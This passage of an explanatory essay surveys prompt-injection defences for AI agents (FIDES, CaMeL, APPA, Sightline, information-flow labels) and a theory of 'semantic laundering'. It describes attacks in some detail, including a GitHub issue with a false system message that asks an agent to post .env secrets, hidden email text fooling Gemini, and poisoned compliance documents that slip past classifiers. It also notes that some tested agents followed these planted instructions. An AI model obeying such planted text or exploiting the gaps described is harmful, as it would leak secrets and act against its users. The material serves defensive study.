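Ordinary code enforces both rules, so they hold even if the model follows the planted email's instructions. The second rule alone would limit what the attacker could learn but would still let the attacker steer the agent. That rule has to cover every way data can leave, including the loading of images from outside addresses, which EchoLeak used.

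With only these parts, FIDES would block the user's own request along with the attack, because sending the summary is a consequential action and the agent has read untrusted emails. FIDES therefore hides the untrusted text from the main model. It stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. If the user wants three emails sent to a colleague on Slack, the model can give the variable's name as the message, and the harness fills in the text. The tool and recipient are still trusted because the user's request determined them, and the policy can allow untrusted text in the message field.

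Summarizing the emails is harder because a model has to read them. FIDES gives them to a second model that has no tools, then stores that model's answer in another variable. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023. An instruction in one of the emails can still make the second model write a false or empty summary, but it cannot change the recipient.

Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what the text contains. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting proposed in the emails, the next step depends on whether there is one. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and pass only that answer to the main model. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and participants into a variable, whose contents go to the calendar without being shown to the main model.

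A choice among *n* fixed options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold a planted instruction. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject an untrusted sentence. An attacker can still make the answer false, for example by inventing a meeting, and a task that asks a hundred such questions gives the attacker up to a hundred bits of influence.

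FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that if the agent takes a given series of steps, private data cannot change what an outsider sees of those steps. It does not try to stop every implicit flow, so the outsider may still learn something from which steps the agent took. For example, an agent that writes to a doctor only when a test is positive reveals the result just by writing. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

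### The 2025 results and a weaker benchmark

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 36 attacker goals and 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES carried out 21, because nothing prevented its main model from opening the hidden variables. With checks, neither carried out any.

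The checks made both less useful. This table gives the percentage of tasks each completed when nobody attacked:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where most tools could run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a model better at reasoning, raised the travel figure to 68 percent. With o1, FIDES's task completion rate was on average 16 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same checks.

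Many of the remaining failures were by design. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment the file calls for, as it would block one requested by an attacker. One banking task succeeded on weak evidence. The user had asked for a new password if there was a suspicious transaction, and the agent judged by the amounts alone because the descriptions were in variables it never opened.

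The result of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence of security than it appears. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one of its attacks uses. A company that installs FIDES has to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from. The researchers also excluded some successes that AgentDojo had counted, including messages the policy allowed and attacks that only changed the wording of a text. Those exclusions are fair in a test of whether FIDES enforces its rules, but an attacker who wants to mislead a reader only needs to get a false sentence into a summary. The tested version also did not restrict the second model to fixed answers, so the results don't show whether that part of the design works.

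AgentDojo is also dated. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, followed none of the benchmark's planted instructions in 160 office trials without a defence, or in 60 more trials that used five families of attack. GPT-4o had followed them 31 percent of the time. A defence tested on the newer model would therefore record no successful attacks even if it did nothing.

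The newer model is still not safe without a defence. On AgentThreatBench, a different set of tests, it committed 17 violations in 120 undefended trials. When its instructions encouraged it to follow embedded commands, the number rose to 60. Evaluating new defences requires tests that current models still fail.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), describe a system called CaMeL that resembles a parameterised query more closely. In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task:

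```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = extract(notes, "Bob's email address")
send_email(address, report)
```

A separate interpreter runs the program. A second model without tools does the extraction, as in FIDES. The program contains all its steps before the system opens the notes, so a sentence planted in the notes cannot add another.

An untrusted file can still supply a different address for Bob. The program would then run as written and send the report to the attacker, just as a placeholder in a database query accepts another customer's number. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and who may read it, so its interpreter can stop the program from sending a private report to an address taken from an untrusted file.

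FIDES is more flexible because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do list. Nobody can write a program for that request before reading the list. FIDES can open the list and plan from it, but the context then takes on the list's label. If the list is untrusted, the consequential tasks on it need approval or a more permissive policy. In AgentDojo, the right steps depended on the data in 5 percent of the office tasks and 44 percent of the banking tasks. A program with branches could handle some of these, such as a payment that depends on a balance, but not tasks where the data contains the assignment itself.

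### A hostile issue on GitHub

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES with an agent that sorts bug reports, called issues, for a software project on GitHub. The agent can read issues, post comments, and read and change files.

An attacker submits a plausible bug report that ends with a false system message. The message claims that the user has authorised access to the project's secrets, and asks the agent to open `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post its contents as a comment. In the demonstration, the main model reads the issue directly and believes it:

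| What the agent does | Label of the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Opens `.env` | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Tries to post the contents | Untrusted, private | Stopped, because a comment may contain only public data |

The developer can have the framework ask a person for approval at this point instead of refusing. If the false message had told the agent to change a file, the framework would have stopped that too, because the file-writing tool can't run in an untrusted context. By default, the framework also hides the issue in a variable and has a second model summarise it, so the false message never reaches the main model. Microsoft switched this default off to show that the checks work even when the attack has fooled the model.

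The secret is safe, but the attacker might still be able to publish something in the project's name. Microsoft's introduction states that the agent cannot comment while untrusted content is in its context, but the code gives the comment tool only a limit on confidentiality and no rule about trust. If the attacker had used the false message to request a fake security notice made up of public words, the context would have stayed public and the comment would have been within the limit. A stricter default for tools without a trust rule would prevent this, but there seems to be none, since in the demonstration the agent opens `.env` in an untrusted context with a tool that has no such rule.

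Microsoft's design for GitHub's own tools takes the same approach. It prevents an agent from posting publicly when its context is both untrusted and private, and lets work that involves only public repositories proceed without interruption. This is a sensible rule against theft, but it doesn't stop a stranger's words from appearing under somebody else's name, as happened with Coca-Cola's replies. A developer could make the comment tool refuse untrusted contexts, but then an agent that had read an issue would need a person's approval to answer it, and answering issues is part of its job.

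Unlabelled tools are a larger gap. The framework treats their results as trusted and public, the least restrictive label on both scales. If the developer forgot to label the tool that reads issues, the attacker's text would count as trusted and could lead the agent to change files. Without a label on the tool that reads files, the passwords would count as public and the agent could post them. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has asked developers whether unlabelled results should count as untrusted. It has also suggested inferring labels from tools' existing descriptions, so that anything from the open internet would count as untrusted and anything behind a login as private. In June 2026 Microsoft still described the feature as experimental, and it worked only in Python.

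### Label creep

Joins can only make labels stricter. If each tool result independently has a one in ten chance of being untrusted, the chance that an agent's context is still trusted after 20 calls is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. Once the context is untrusted, every consequential action needs approval or fails. Security researchers call this label creep. In Microsoft's framework, one hostile issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the issue from the context.

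One remedy is to divide the work among several agents, so that a label on one does not affect the others. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation without a language model to test how much this helps. Groups of agents worked through random tasks, usually of 20 tool calls each. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and an agent that received labelled material kept the label permanently. The researchers counted the calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

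Groups did better when agents could contact each other directly. The correlation between the share of possible links present and the loss was −0.96, across only nine layouts. In a star, where a hub passes on every message, the hub picks up labels from some agents and can spread them to the rest. With four sensitive calls, the star had about 5 percentage points more labelled calls than an ideal layout for the same task, and a ring had about 3 points more.

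Adding agents also reduced the spread, but it created more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents helped in every layout. For example, a company might have one agent that handles only banking.

Even in the ideal layout, an agent that needs a sensitive result still has to receive the result's label, and nothing in the simulation could remove that label afterward. The simulation probably overstates the practical loss, because it counts every labelled call, including many, such as calculations, that would be harmless under any label. But it supports Gregory and colleagues' conclusion that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

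### Finding out which inputs the model used

Label creep would be slower if the harness could detect which parts of a prompt had affected the answer. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from a model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier words to produce the next one. In the models the paper mainly studies, only attention carries information from one position in the text to another. The paper proves that, for small changes to an input, a passage that receives no attention along any route has no effect on the output.

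In practice, a model gives every passage at least a little attention. The paper also proves that a model can attend heavily to a passage without using it, and that a passage with almost no attention can decide the answer. So attention alone cannot guarantee that a label is safe to remove. Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then scores each passage and removes the labels of those below a threshold.

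The threshold comes from examples in which the passage did affect the answer. The researchers draw one from each of *n* groups of related software projects, choose an acceptable miss rate α, and set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋

With 999 groups and a miss rate of 1 percent, *k* is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new passage that affects the answer has at most a 1 percent chance of scoring below this threshold if it comes from the same kind of source as the examples.

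On prompts from 2,103 groups of projects absent from its training data, Sightline missed about 1 percent of the real influences and removed between 44 and 66 percent of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The best competing method for each model removed 22 to 38 percent. Sightline takes a fifth of a second or less per call, and it can analyze a closed model's answers using an open model. In this collection, though, only 12 to 14 percent of the inputs had no effect on the answer, so the safe assumption that every input affects the answer was correct for the rest.

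Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on agents under attack in AgentDojo. With a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, Sightline removed half of the label creep and missed 3.9 percent of the real influences. A policy like FIDES's, using Sightline's labels, still stopped all 34 tool calls that would have carried out an attack. The sample is small, though, and a policy with a true failure rate of 8 percent would also stop all 34 about one time in twenty.

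A more serious limit is that the guarantee holds only on average over ordinary cases. An attacker can look for text that influences the model while drawing little attention, and such text would not resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Errors were also more common when the model was very confident in its answer. In one analysis, Sightline missed 5 percent of influences overall but 10 percent of those on the most confident fifth of outputs. Short, confident decisions often determine an agent's next action. Each miss removes the untrusted label from text that an untrusted source has influenced, so the tracker itself would make untrusted input appear trusted.

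### Continuing after a refusal

APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues' system, keeps the strict joins and tries to give the agent a way to proceed when a check fails. Reading more material won't make the check pass, because another join can only add restrictions. If the check failed because of the labels, APPA offers either a one-time approval for that exact action or an approved conversion, such as a program that removes personal details. If a required step is missing, the agent can complete it and try again.

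The agent can also avoid the problem by reading untrusted material in a temporary branch. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label, opens the web page, and becomes untrusted, while the main conversation stays as it was. The branch can return an answer only in a form that the main agent fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity level from a short list, with no free text. APPA then discards the branch. As in FIDES, a hostile page can still make the branch return a false value of the right form. Whoever sets up the system decides whether to treat that value as trusted.

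APPA handles unlabelled tools more cautiously than Microsoft's framework. It records their results as unknown and lets the agent continue until an action depends on the missing label. If no approved procedure can then supply the label, APPA blocks the action.

It also evaluates an action using the label the context would have afterwards. If a tool reads a confidential file and emails it in a single step, a check of the current label would allow the call because the context contains nothing private yet.

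In 1,320 test runs with three recent models, no attack succeeded against APPA, and it completed 64 to 91 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the test. On the paper's own benchmark of office work, APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88 percent of the tasks. Completion fell to 56.5 percent without the temporary branches and to 35 percent without the suggested ways forward. Removing these recovery methods did not let any attack succeed.

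Two configurations of FIDES completed 36 to 46 percent of the same office tasks, and 26 to 35 percent of their runs included a violation. This comparison is weak because the researchers designed the benchmark around APPA's features, and their FIDES policies left out many of its rules, such as the order in which steps must happen. On AgentThreatBench, which other people wrote, one FIDES configuration completed more tasks than APPA with one of the three models (72.5 percent versus 64.2 percent) when the instructions did not encourage violations.

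In a smaller test, agents had to deliver customer records to people entitled to them and withhold them from people who were not. APPA withheld the records in all 30 forbidden cases and delivered them in 24 of the 30 permitted ones. Both FIDES configurations blocked all 60 deliveries because their policies did not specify which recipient was entitled to which record.

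## When a transformation is benign and when it launders

A shop can safely print a customer's name on a banner, but Coca-Cola got into trouble for turning strangers' tweets into pictures. Both reproduced the words exactly, so accuracy does not explain the difference. This table compares the main cases, with the banner as the harmless one.

| Case | Input, and who chose it | Transformation | Faithful? | What changed | What anyone checked | What would have prevented the harm |
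|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop banner | A name, from the customer | A template fills a blank | Yes | Speaker | Nothing | No harm while only the customer sees it |
| Coca-Cola's replies | Lines of *Mein Kampf*, from Gawker | Text becomes a picture | Yes | Speaker, form, some authority | No check on record | An employee approving each picture |
| Saved-cards query | `2 OR 1=1`, from an attacker | Text joins a database command | Yes | Form, authority | Apostrophes | A parameterised query |
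| Children's captions | Ordinary speech, from a presenter | Speech becomes text | No | Speaker, form | Nothing, unless the uploader reviewed them | A better recogniser, or a review |
| Shrunken picture | Pixels, from an attacker | Resizing | No | Form, authority | The user saw only the full-size version | Confirmation before calendar data leaves |
| Gemini email summary | Hidden text, from the sender | Summary | No | Speaker, form, authority | The reader saw only the visible email | Leaving out invisible text |
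| Hot-dog ranking | A false article, from Thomas Germain | AI answer | Yes | Speaker, authority | Apparently not the claim itself | An independent source |
| EchoLeak | An email, from Aim Labs | Retrieval, then an answer | Retrieval yes, answer no | Authority | Suspicious wording, links, picture addresses | Blocking outside images |
| Compacted history | A forged approval, from a stranger | Summary of an agent's work | Words yes, source no | Speaker, authority | Nothing that exposed the forged label | Keeping roles in a separate field |

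A gain in authority comes closest to separating the harmful cases from the harmless one, the banner. A stranger's content gained authority in every harmful case except the captions, where the recogniser transcribed the speech wrongly. Faithfulness does not separate them, because the software preserved its input in Coca-Cola's replies, the card query and the hot-dog ranking, and all three went wrong. A change of speaker does not separate them either, because the banner also has one.

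### Four rules and what they miss

The most obvious rule, blocking bad content, would have stopped the slur on the New England Patriots' jersey but not Hitler's line about a conscientious civil servant. MediaPost's *Coke Suspends Automated Campaign After Being Tricked Into Tweeting From 'Mein Kampf'* reports that @MeinCoke also used the tag #SignalBoost with Hitler's name. A filter that checked the whole request might therefore have stopped the stunt, but Gawker could easily have left the name out.

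Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested content filters against a subtler attack by planting documents in a store shared by three agents that write business reports. The documents looked like ordinary compliance policies but led the agents to include prohibited customer identifiers. Four safety classifiers flagged nothing in about 500 checks, although they caught every sample from two older attacks. The agents cited the planted policy as their authority and complied in 59 of 65 valid cases. The researchers wrote the documents to get past filters, so the result does not show how often filters fail in practice. But the same policy would have been binding if the company's compliance staff had written it, and a classifier that reads only the text cannot determine who wrote it.

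Another rule keeps input inside its assigned slot, as the parse-tree definition of command injection requires. This stops `2 OR 1=1`, but it would not have stopped the Coca-Cola bot's failure. Each tweet stayed in its slot and left the program's instructions unchanged. The bot failed because it accepted any words in that slot and displayed them under Coca-Cola's name.

For agents, engineers often prefer to stop untrusted data from determining consequential actions. A search may establish that a passage is relevant to a question, but the agent should not let the passage determine its next step on that basis. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update their own memory and skills, describes several systems that restrict untrusted data in this way. Besides CaMeL, it covers DRIFT, which derives the expected tool calls from the user's request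 and checks any departure from them against what the user wanted. ControlValve applies the idea to teams of agents by fixing in advance which agent may call which.

This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because the email could not have determined where the confidential data went. It does not cover Gemini's false warning, because the summariser only displays text and the reader makes the phone call. Engineers could count displaying text as a consequential action, but the rule would then forbid every summary, because a summary has to depend on the email.

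The last candidate rule is that derived content must never gain authority. Xu and colleagues call this non-amplification and apply it to agents' memories. Under this rule, a forged approval from a web page remains untrusted however many times it is summarized. But the rule is too strict, because it would also prevent deliberate endorsements, such as a user confirming an account number.

Non-amplification also misses permissions that were genuine but have become outdated. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Zhang and Zhang to check whether a permission still holds after the agent or its surroundings change. Suppose a manager lets an agent answer customers without review, and somebody later connects it to the refund system. The permission still comes from the manager and its wording hasn't changed, but the manager never considered refunds when giving it.

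### Two definitions of semantic laundering

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, define semantic laundering by the restrictions that a text loses. They attach to each text *t* a set *T*(*t*) of restrictions on its use, such as "not for people outside the company". A language model's summary, paraphrase or translation φ launders the text if

*T*(φ(*t*)) ⊂ *T*(*t*)

In laundering, the new text loses at least one of the old text's restrictions and gains none. In one example, a company has a secret project called Titan. One agent logs "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication". A second version mentions a "flagship project", and a third says only "Improved login security". A system that recognises secrets by keywords finds nothing to restrict in the third version, so a marketing agent may send it to customers.

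Wu and Gong's remedy is to attach restrictions to sources instead of words, and to combine the restrictions when texts are combined, as taint tracking does. They prove that a text then never carries too few restrictions, because rewriting it doesn't change its sources. It may carry too many if the new text no longer reveals anything about the secret. On 200 scenarios they wrote themselves, their system scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, compared with 0.53 when it didn't carry the restrictions forward.

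Taken literally, the formula also applies to a program that removes customers' names from a file so that the company can publish it. Wu and Gong's explanation excludes this case by requiring the meaning to stay the same, but the formula doesn't include that requirement. The formula also does not cover Germain's article unless somebody had already marked it as unfit to repeat as fact, because the article was public and carried no other restriction for an AI answer to drop.

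Germain's article better fits a rival definition, from Romanchuk and Bondar's *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), which is based on the credibility that a claim gains. A weakly supported claim passes through an interface that the system trusts, and the system then treats it as strongly supported, although nobody has added an observation or a valid inference. In their example, an agent consults a "risk expert" that is just another language model. The model answers "High risk", and the software records this guess in the same way as a reading from a database.

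Romanchuk and Bondar propose that engineers separate tools that generate text from tools that observe the world or compute from observations, and that generated text not count as an observation. Their paper is theoretical and has no experiments, and the proposed division is too coarse for some of the cases here. For example, a search tool that fetches Germain's page accurately observes the page, but the page contains a false claim.

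Chen and colleagues' survey distinguishes laundering from provenance loss. Provenance loss removes the record of an item's source, contributor or derivation. Laundering occurs when the item then appears to have a stronger role than its origin justifies. A note that has lost its source therefore need not do harm, as long as the system treats the source as unknown.

The survey illustrates how a sentence can change roles while its wording stays the same. Its example tells an agent to "choose the fastest option even if it costs more". On a web page, this is a stranger's claim. If the agent stores it as the user's preference, it affects later advice, and if it becomes part of a tool request, it may determine a purchase.

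AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark the survey describes, tests whether memory systems preserve this difference. It gives them pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same statement, but only one has a source that permits the later use. If a system writes the same memory for both, it has lost the difference, even though the memory is true.

### A general rule

The cases support a rule that combines these ideas. The wording is a synthesis of the cases and does not come from any one of the works discussed, and no experiment has tested it as a whole:

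A transformation is benign for a given use if its output gets no more authority than the least trusted source that helped determine it, or if someone entitled to endorse the output does so.

A source determines the output if different content from that source could have changed the output in a way that matters for the use. The customer who wrote "urgent" in a review determined the shop's discount, although no part of the review appeared in the discount. The converter can also be a source. A speech recogniser determined the word "crap" in the children's captions, so the word should have been trusted only as much as a recogniser's guess, not as much as the presenter's own speech.

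The rule therefore requires a record of everything that influenced an output, not just a list of the sources that support it. Wang and colleagues distinguish between the two. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email determined what Copilot did with the confidential data, but Copilot did not cite the email.

The record also has to last as long as the data. When Ahad and colleagues had FIDES process documents in one session and retrieve them from storage in another, it lost the untrusted label in 101 of 110 cases. Storing the label with the document blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. FIDES was not designed to cover storage between sessions, so this failure does not show a fault in its rules.

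The phrase "relative to a given use" matters because a source can be trustworthy for one use and not for another. A job candidate is a good source for their own phone number but a poor one for whether they should get the job. A hiring system may therefore take the number from a summary of the candidate's CV, but it should not let the summary determine the hiring decision.

### Who may raise trust

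The exception for endorsement is the weakest part of the rule, because an attacker who can trigger endorsements can get around the rest of it. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem with declassification, which means deliberately making secret information less restricted. Useful programs have to reveal a little secret information, as a password checker does when it rejects a guess.

In 2001 Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches it. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that breaks this requirement:

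*p* := *u* × *s*

Everyone can see *p*, the attacker can change *u*, and *s* is secret. If *u* starts at 0, someone who only watches sees 0 and learns nothing, but an attacker who sets *u* to 1 can read *s*.

Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, state the requirement formally. For any two states of the system, *s* and *s*′, and any two attacks, *a* and *a*′:

if *s*[*a*] ≅ *s*′[*a*], then *s*[*a*′] ≈ *s*′[*a*′]

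Both signs mean the attacker sees no difference between the two runs, and ≅ also requires the program to finish. So if an attacker cannot distinguish two states with one attack, no other attack may let them do so. In the example, setting *u* to 0 hides whether the secret is 3 or 5, but setting it to 1 reveals which. Chong and Myers call influencing what a program declassifies a "laundering attack". EchoLeak did this through an email with instructions for Copilot on which data to send out.

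Strict robustness rules out some reasonable programs. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic give the example of a business that sells information. An untrusted customer chooses which item to receive, and so controls what the program releases, but the seller accepts any choice as long as the customer pays. Myers and his colleagues therefore let the programmer endorse the customer's choice. To check the rest of the program, they treat the endorsed value as if it could be any value and require that the attacker gain no further control over the release.

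They also forbid endorsement at any point in the program that an attacker can steer. This simplified example breaks that rule:

```
if stranger_agrees:
    approved = endorse(strangers_request)
if approved:
    release(secret)
```

The stranger controls whether the endorsement happens and therefore whether the program releases the secret. An agent that asks its user for approval only when a web page looks suspicious has the same flaw, because the page's author can make the page look harmless. Coca-Cola's bot had this flaw too, because the person who added the hashtag could also have written the tweet.

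Even an endorsement that the attacker did not trigger can be unsafe if the data contains secrets its supplier could not read. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) describe a sealed-bid auction in which Bob submits Alice's bid plus one. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but the program lets him use it in a calculation. If the auctioneer endorses the result as Bob's own bid, Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore propose transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse information only if the supplier could have read it.

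Kanniwadi and Myers prove that, in their small programming language, an attacker who can freely change untrusted data achieves no more than one who can interfere only where the program declassifies or endorses something. Reviewers looking for faults can therefore concentrate on those points. The proof applies to programs that pass the researchers' checker, so for an AI agent it could at most cover a harness written in such a language, not the model's own decisions.

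### Redesigning the Coca-Cola bot

Under the general rule, Coca-Cola could either limit what a stranger's tweet determined or have an employee endorse each picture.

Coca-Cola could have limited the tweet's influence by drawing eight pictures in advance from its own cheerful words and letting the bot choose one for each reply. The stranger's tweet would then have contributed at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the picture and none of its text, so Gawker would have received only Coca-Cola's words. But the campaign would have lost its main idea, which was to transform the nasty words themselves. Strangers would also still have chosen where the replies went, so a cheerful picture could have appeared under a tweet about somebody's death.

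To keep the original idea, the bot would queue its pictures for an employee to approve, and using the hashtag would only be a request for a place in the queue. The employee would see the words, the accounts that wrote and tagged them, and recent pictures involving either account. With that context, the employee would probably have spotted Gawker's stunt. Each approval would cover one picture and expire if anyone edited the text.

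A notice in the picture itself would show that the words came from somebody else's tweet, and would remain when people shared the image without its caption. Naming the author would be more informative, but could also direct Coca-Cola's 2.8 million followers at a private person. Because approval takes time, Coca-Cola could have used the prepared pictures during the game and the queue afterwards.

### Redesigning an email summariser

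For an email summariser, the main task is to keep the sender's claims separate from the provider's own statements. The model would read the message without access to other mail or to any tools. Ordinary code would then display each kind of information according to its source:

| What the reader sees | What determines it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | The sender's message | Inform the reader, under a fixed label with the sender's address |
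| An amount, date or phone number | The visible message | Inform the reader, with a link to its place in the message |
| A security alert | The provider's account records | Warn the reader in the provider's name |
| A calendar entry or payment | The message and the user's confirmation | Take effect with exactly the details that the user confirmed |

Removing invisible text before the model summarizes the message would stop 0DIN's attack on Gemini, and checking amounts against the visible message would catch the false invoice total. If an attacker put a false warning in visible text, the summary might repeat it, but only under the sender's address. The model could not create a security alert, because alerts would appear in a place the model cannot write to.

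If the service later stores the summary as a memory, it would store the sender's address and the untrusted label with it.

This design would still accurately summarise a lie in the visible text. Showing the sender's address offers limited protection, since attackers sometimes use genuine accounts. The comparison with the visible text would miss a summary that paired a correct date with the wrong event. Both redesigns are sketches, so their cost and usability are unknown.

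### Objections

The general rule is a security requirement for software but more of a design goal for what people read. A harness can enforce a label, and ordinary code can guarantee that the limit on authority holds for a payment. But readers may not notice a label, people can crop it out of a screenshot, and Li and Aral's experiment suggests that references can increase trust even when one of them is bad. For belief, a designer can only make the source hard to miss and avoid making a stranger's text look like an official notice.

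Coca-Cola could not safely endorse every picture in advance by building a bot that published them under its name. Myers and colleagues' test for endorsement allows an information seller to endorse any choice in advance because the seller does not care which item the customer picks. Coca-Cola did care which words appeared, as it showed by deleting the tweets. If building the bot were enough to endorse its replies, they would satisfy the general rule and the rule would be useless. A company is still answerable for what its bot publishes, whether or not anyone looked at it first.

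Even careful human approvers make mistakes. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory system that promotes an item only after several endorsements. Limiting how many identities attackers control can prevent them from reaching the required number by themselves, but honest participants can still be fooled into endorsing a poisoned item. Adding approvers helps less than multiplying their individual error rates would suggest, because the same convincing text may deceive all of them. It is more useful to show approvers the exact action and its origin, taken from the harness's records rather than the model's description.

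Recording endorsements at least makes mistakes easier to trace. In Ahad and colleagues' tests, an automated method for finding the cause of a failure attributed the failure to the model in all 64 cases, although the planted document was responsible. Retraining the model would leave the document in place, and deleting the document may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues cite an attack in which poisoned records led an agent to write a reusable skill, and 80 percent of the attacks that worked through such skills continued after the records were gone. A repair therefore has to cover everything derived from the mistaken endorsement.

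The general rule will sometimes block useful work. Label creep and the memory filter that Cerruti and colleagues tested are both examples. Limiting the rule to particular uses means it blocks less, but when a stranger's document contains the assignment itself, somebody still has to decide whether to trust it. Content filters, an alternative to the rule, can also block useful work. Ahad and colleagues report that one filter blocked 80 percent of legitimate compliance documents and still missed half of their attacks.

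Finally, correctly attributed content can still do harm. An accurate caption can spread a slander, and a clearly labelled quotation can reveal somebody's home address. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which memories about a user made a model more likely to answer a harmful request, because the personal details made the request seem innocent. The memories were accurate and came from the user, so they had not been laundered. The general rule identifies only laundering, so systems still need separate limits on what they will publish or help with.
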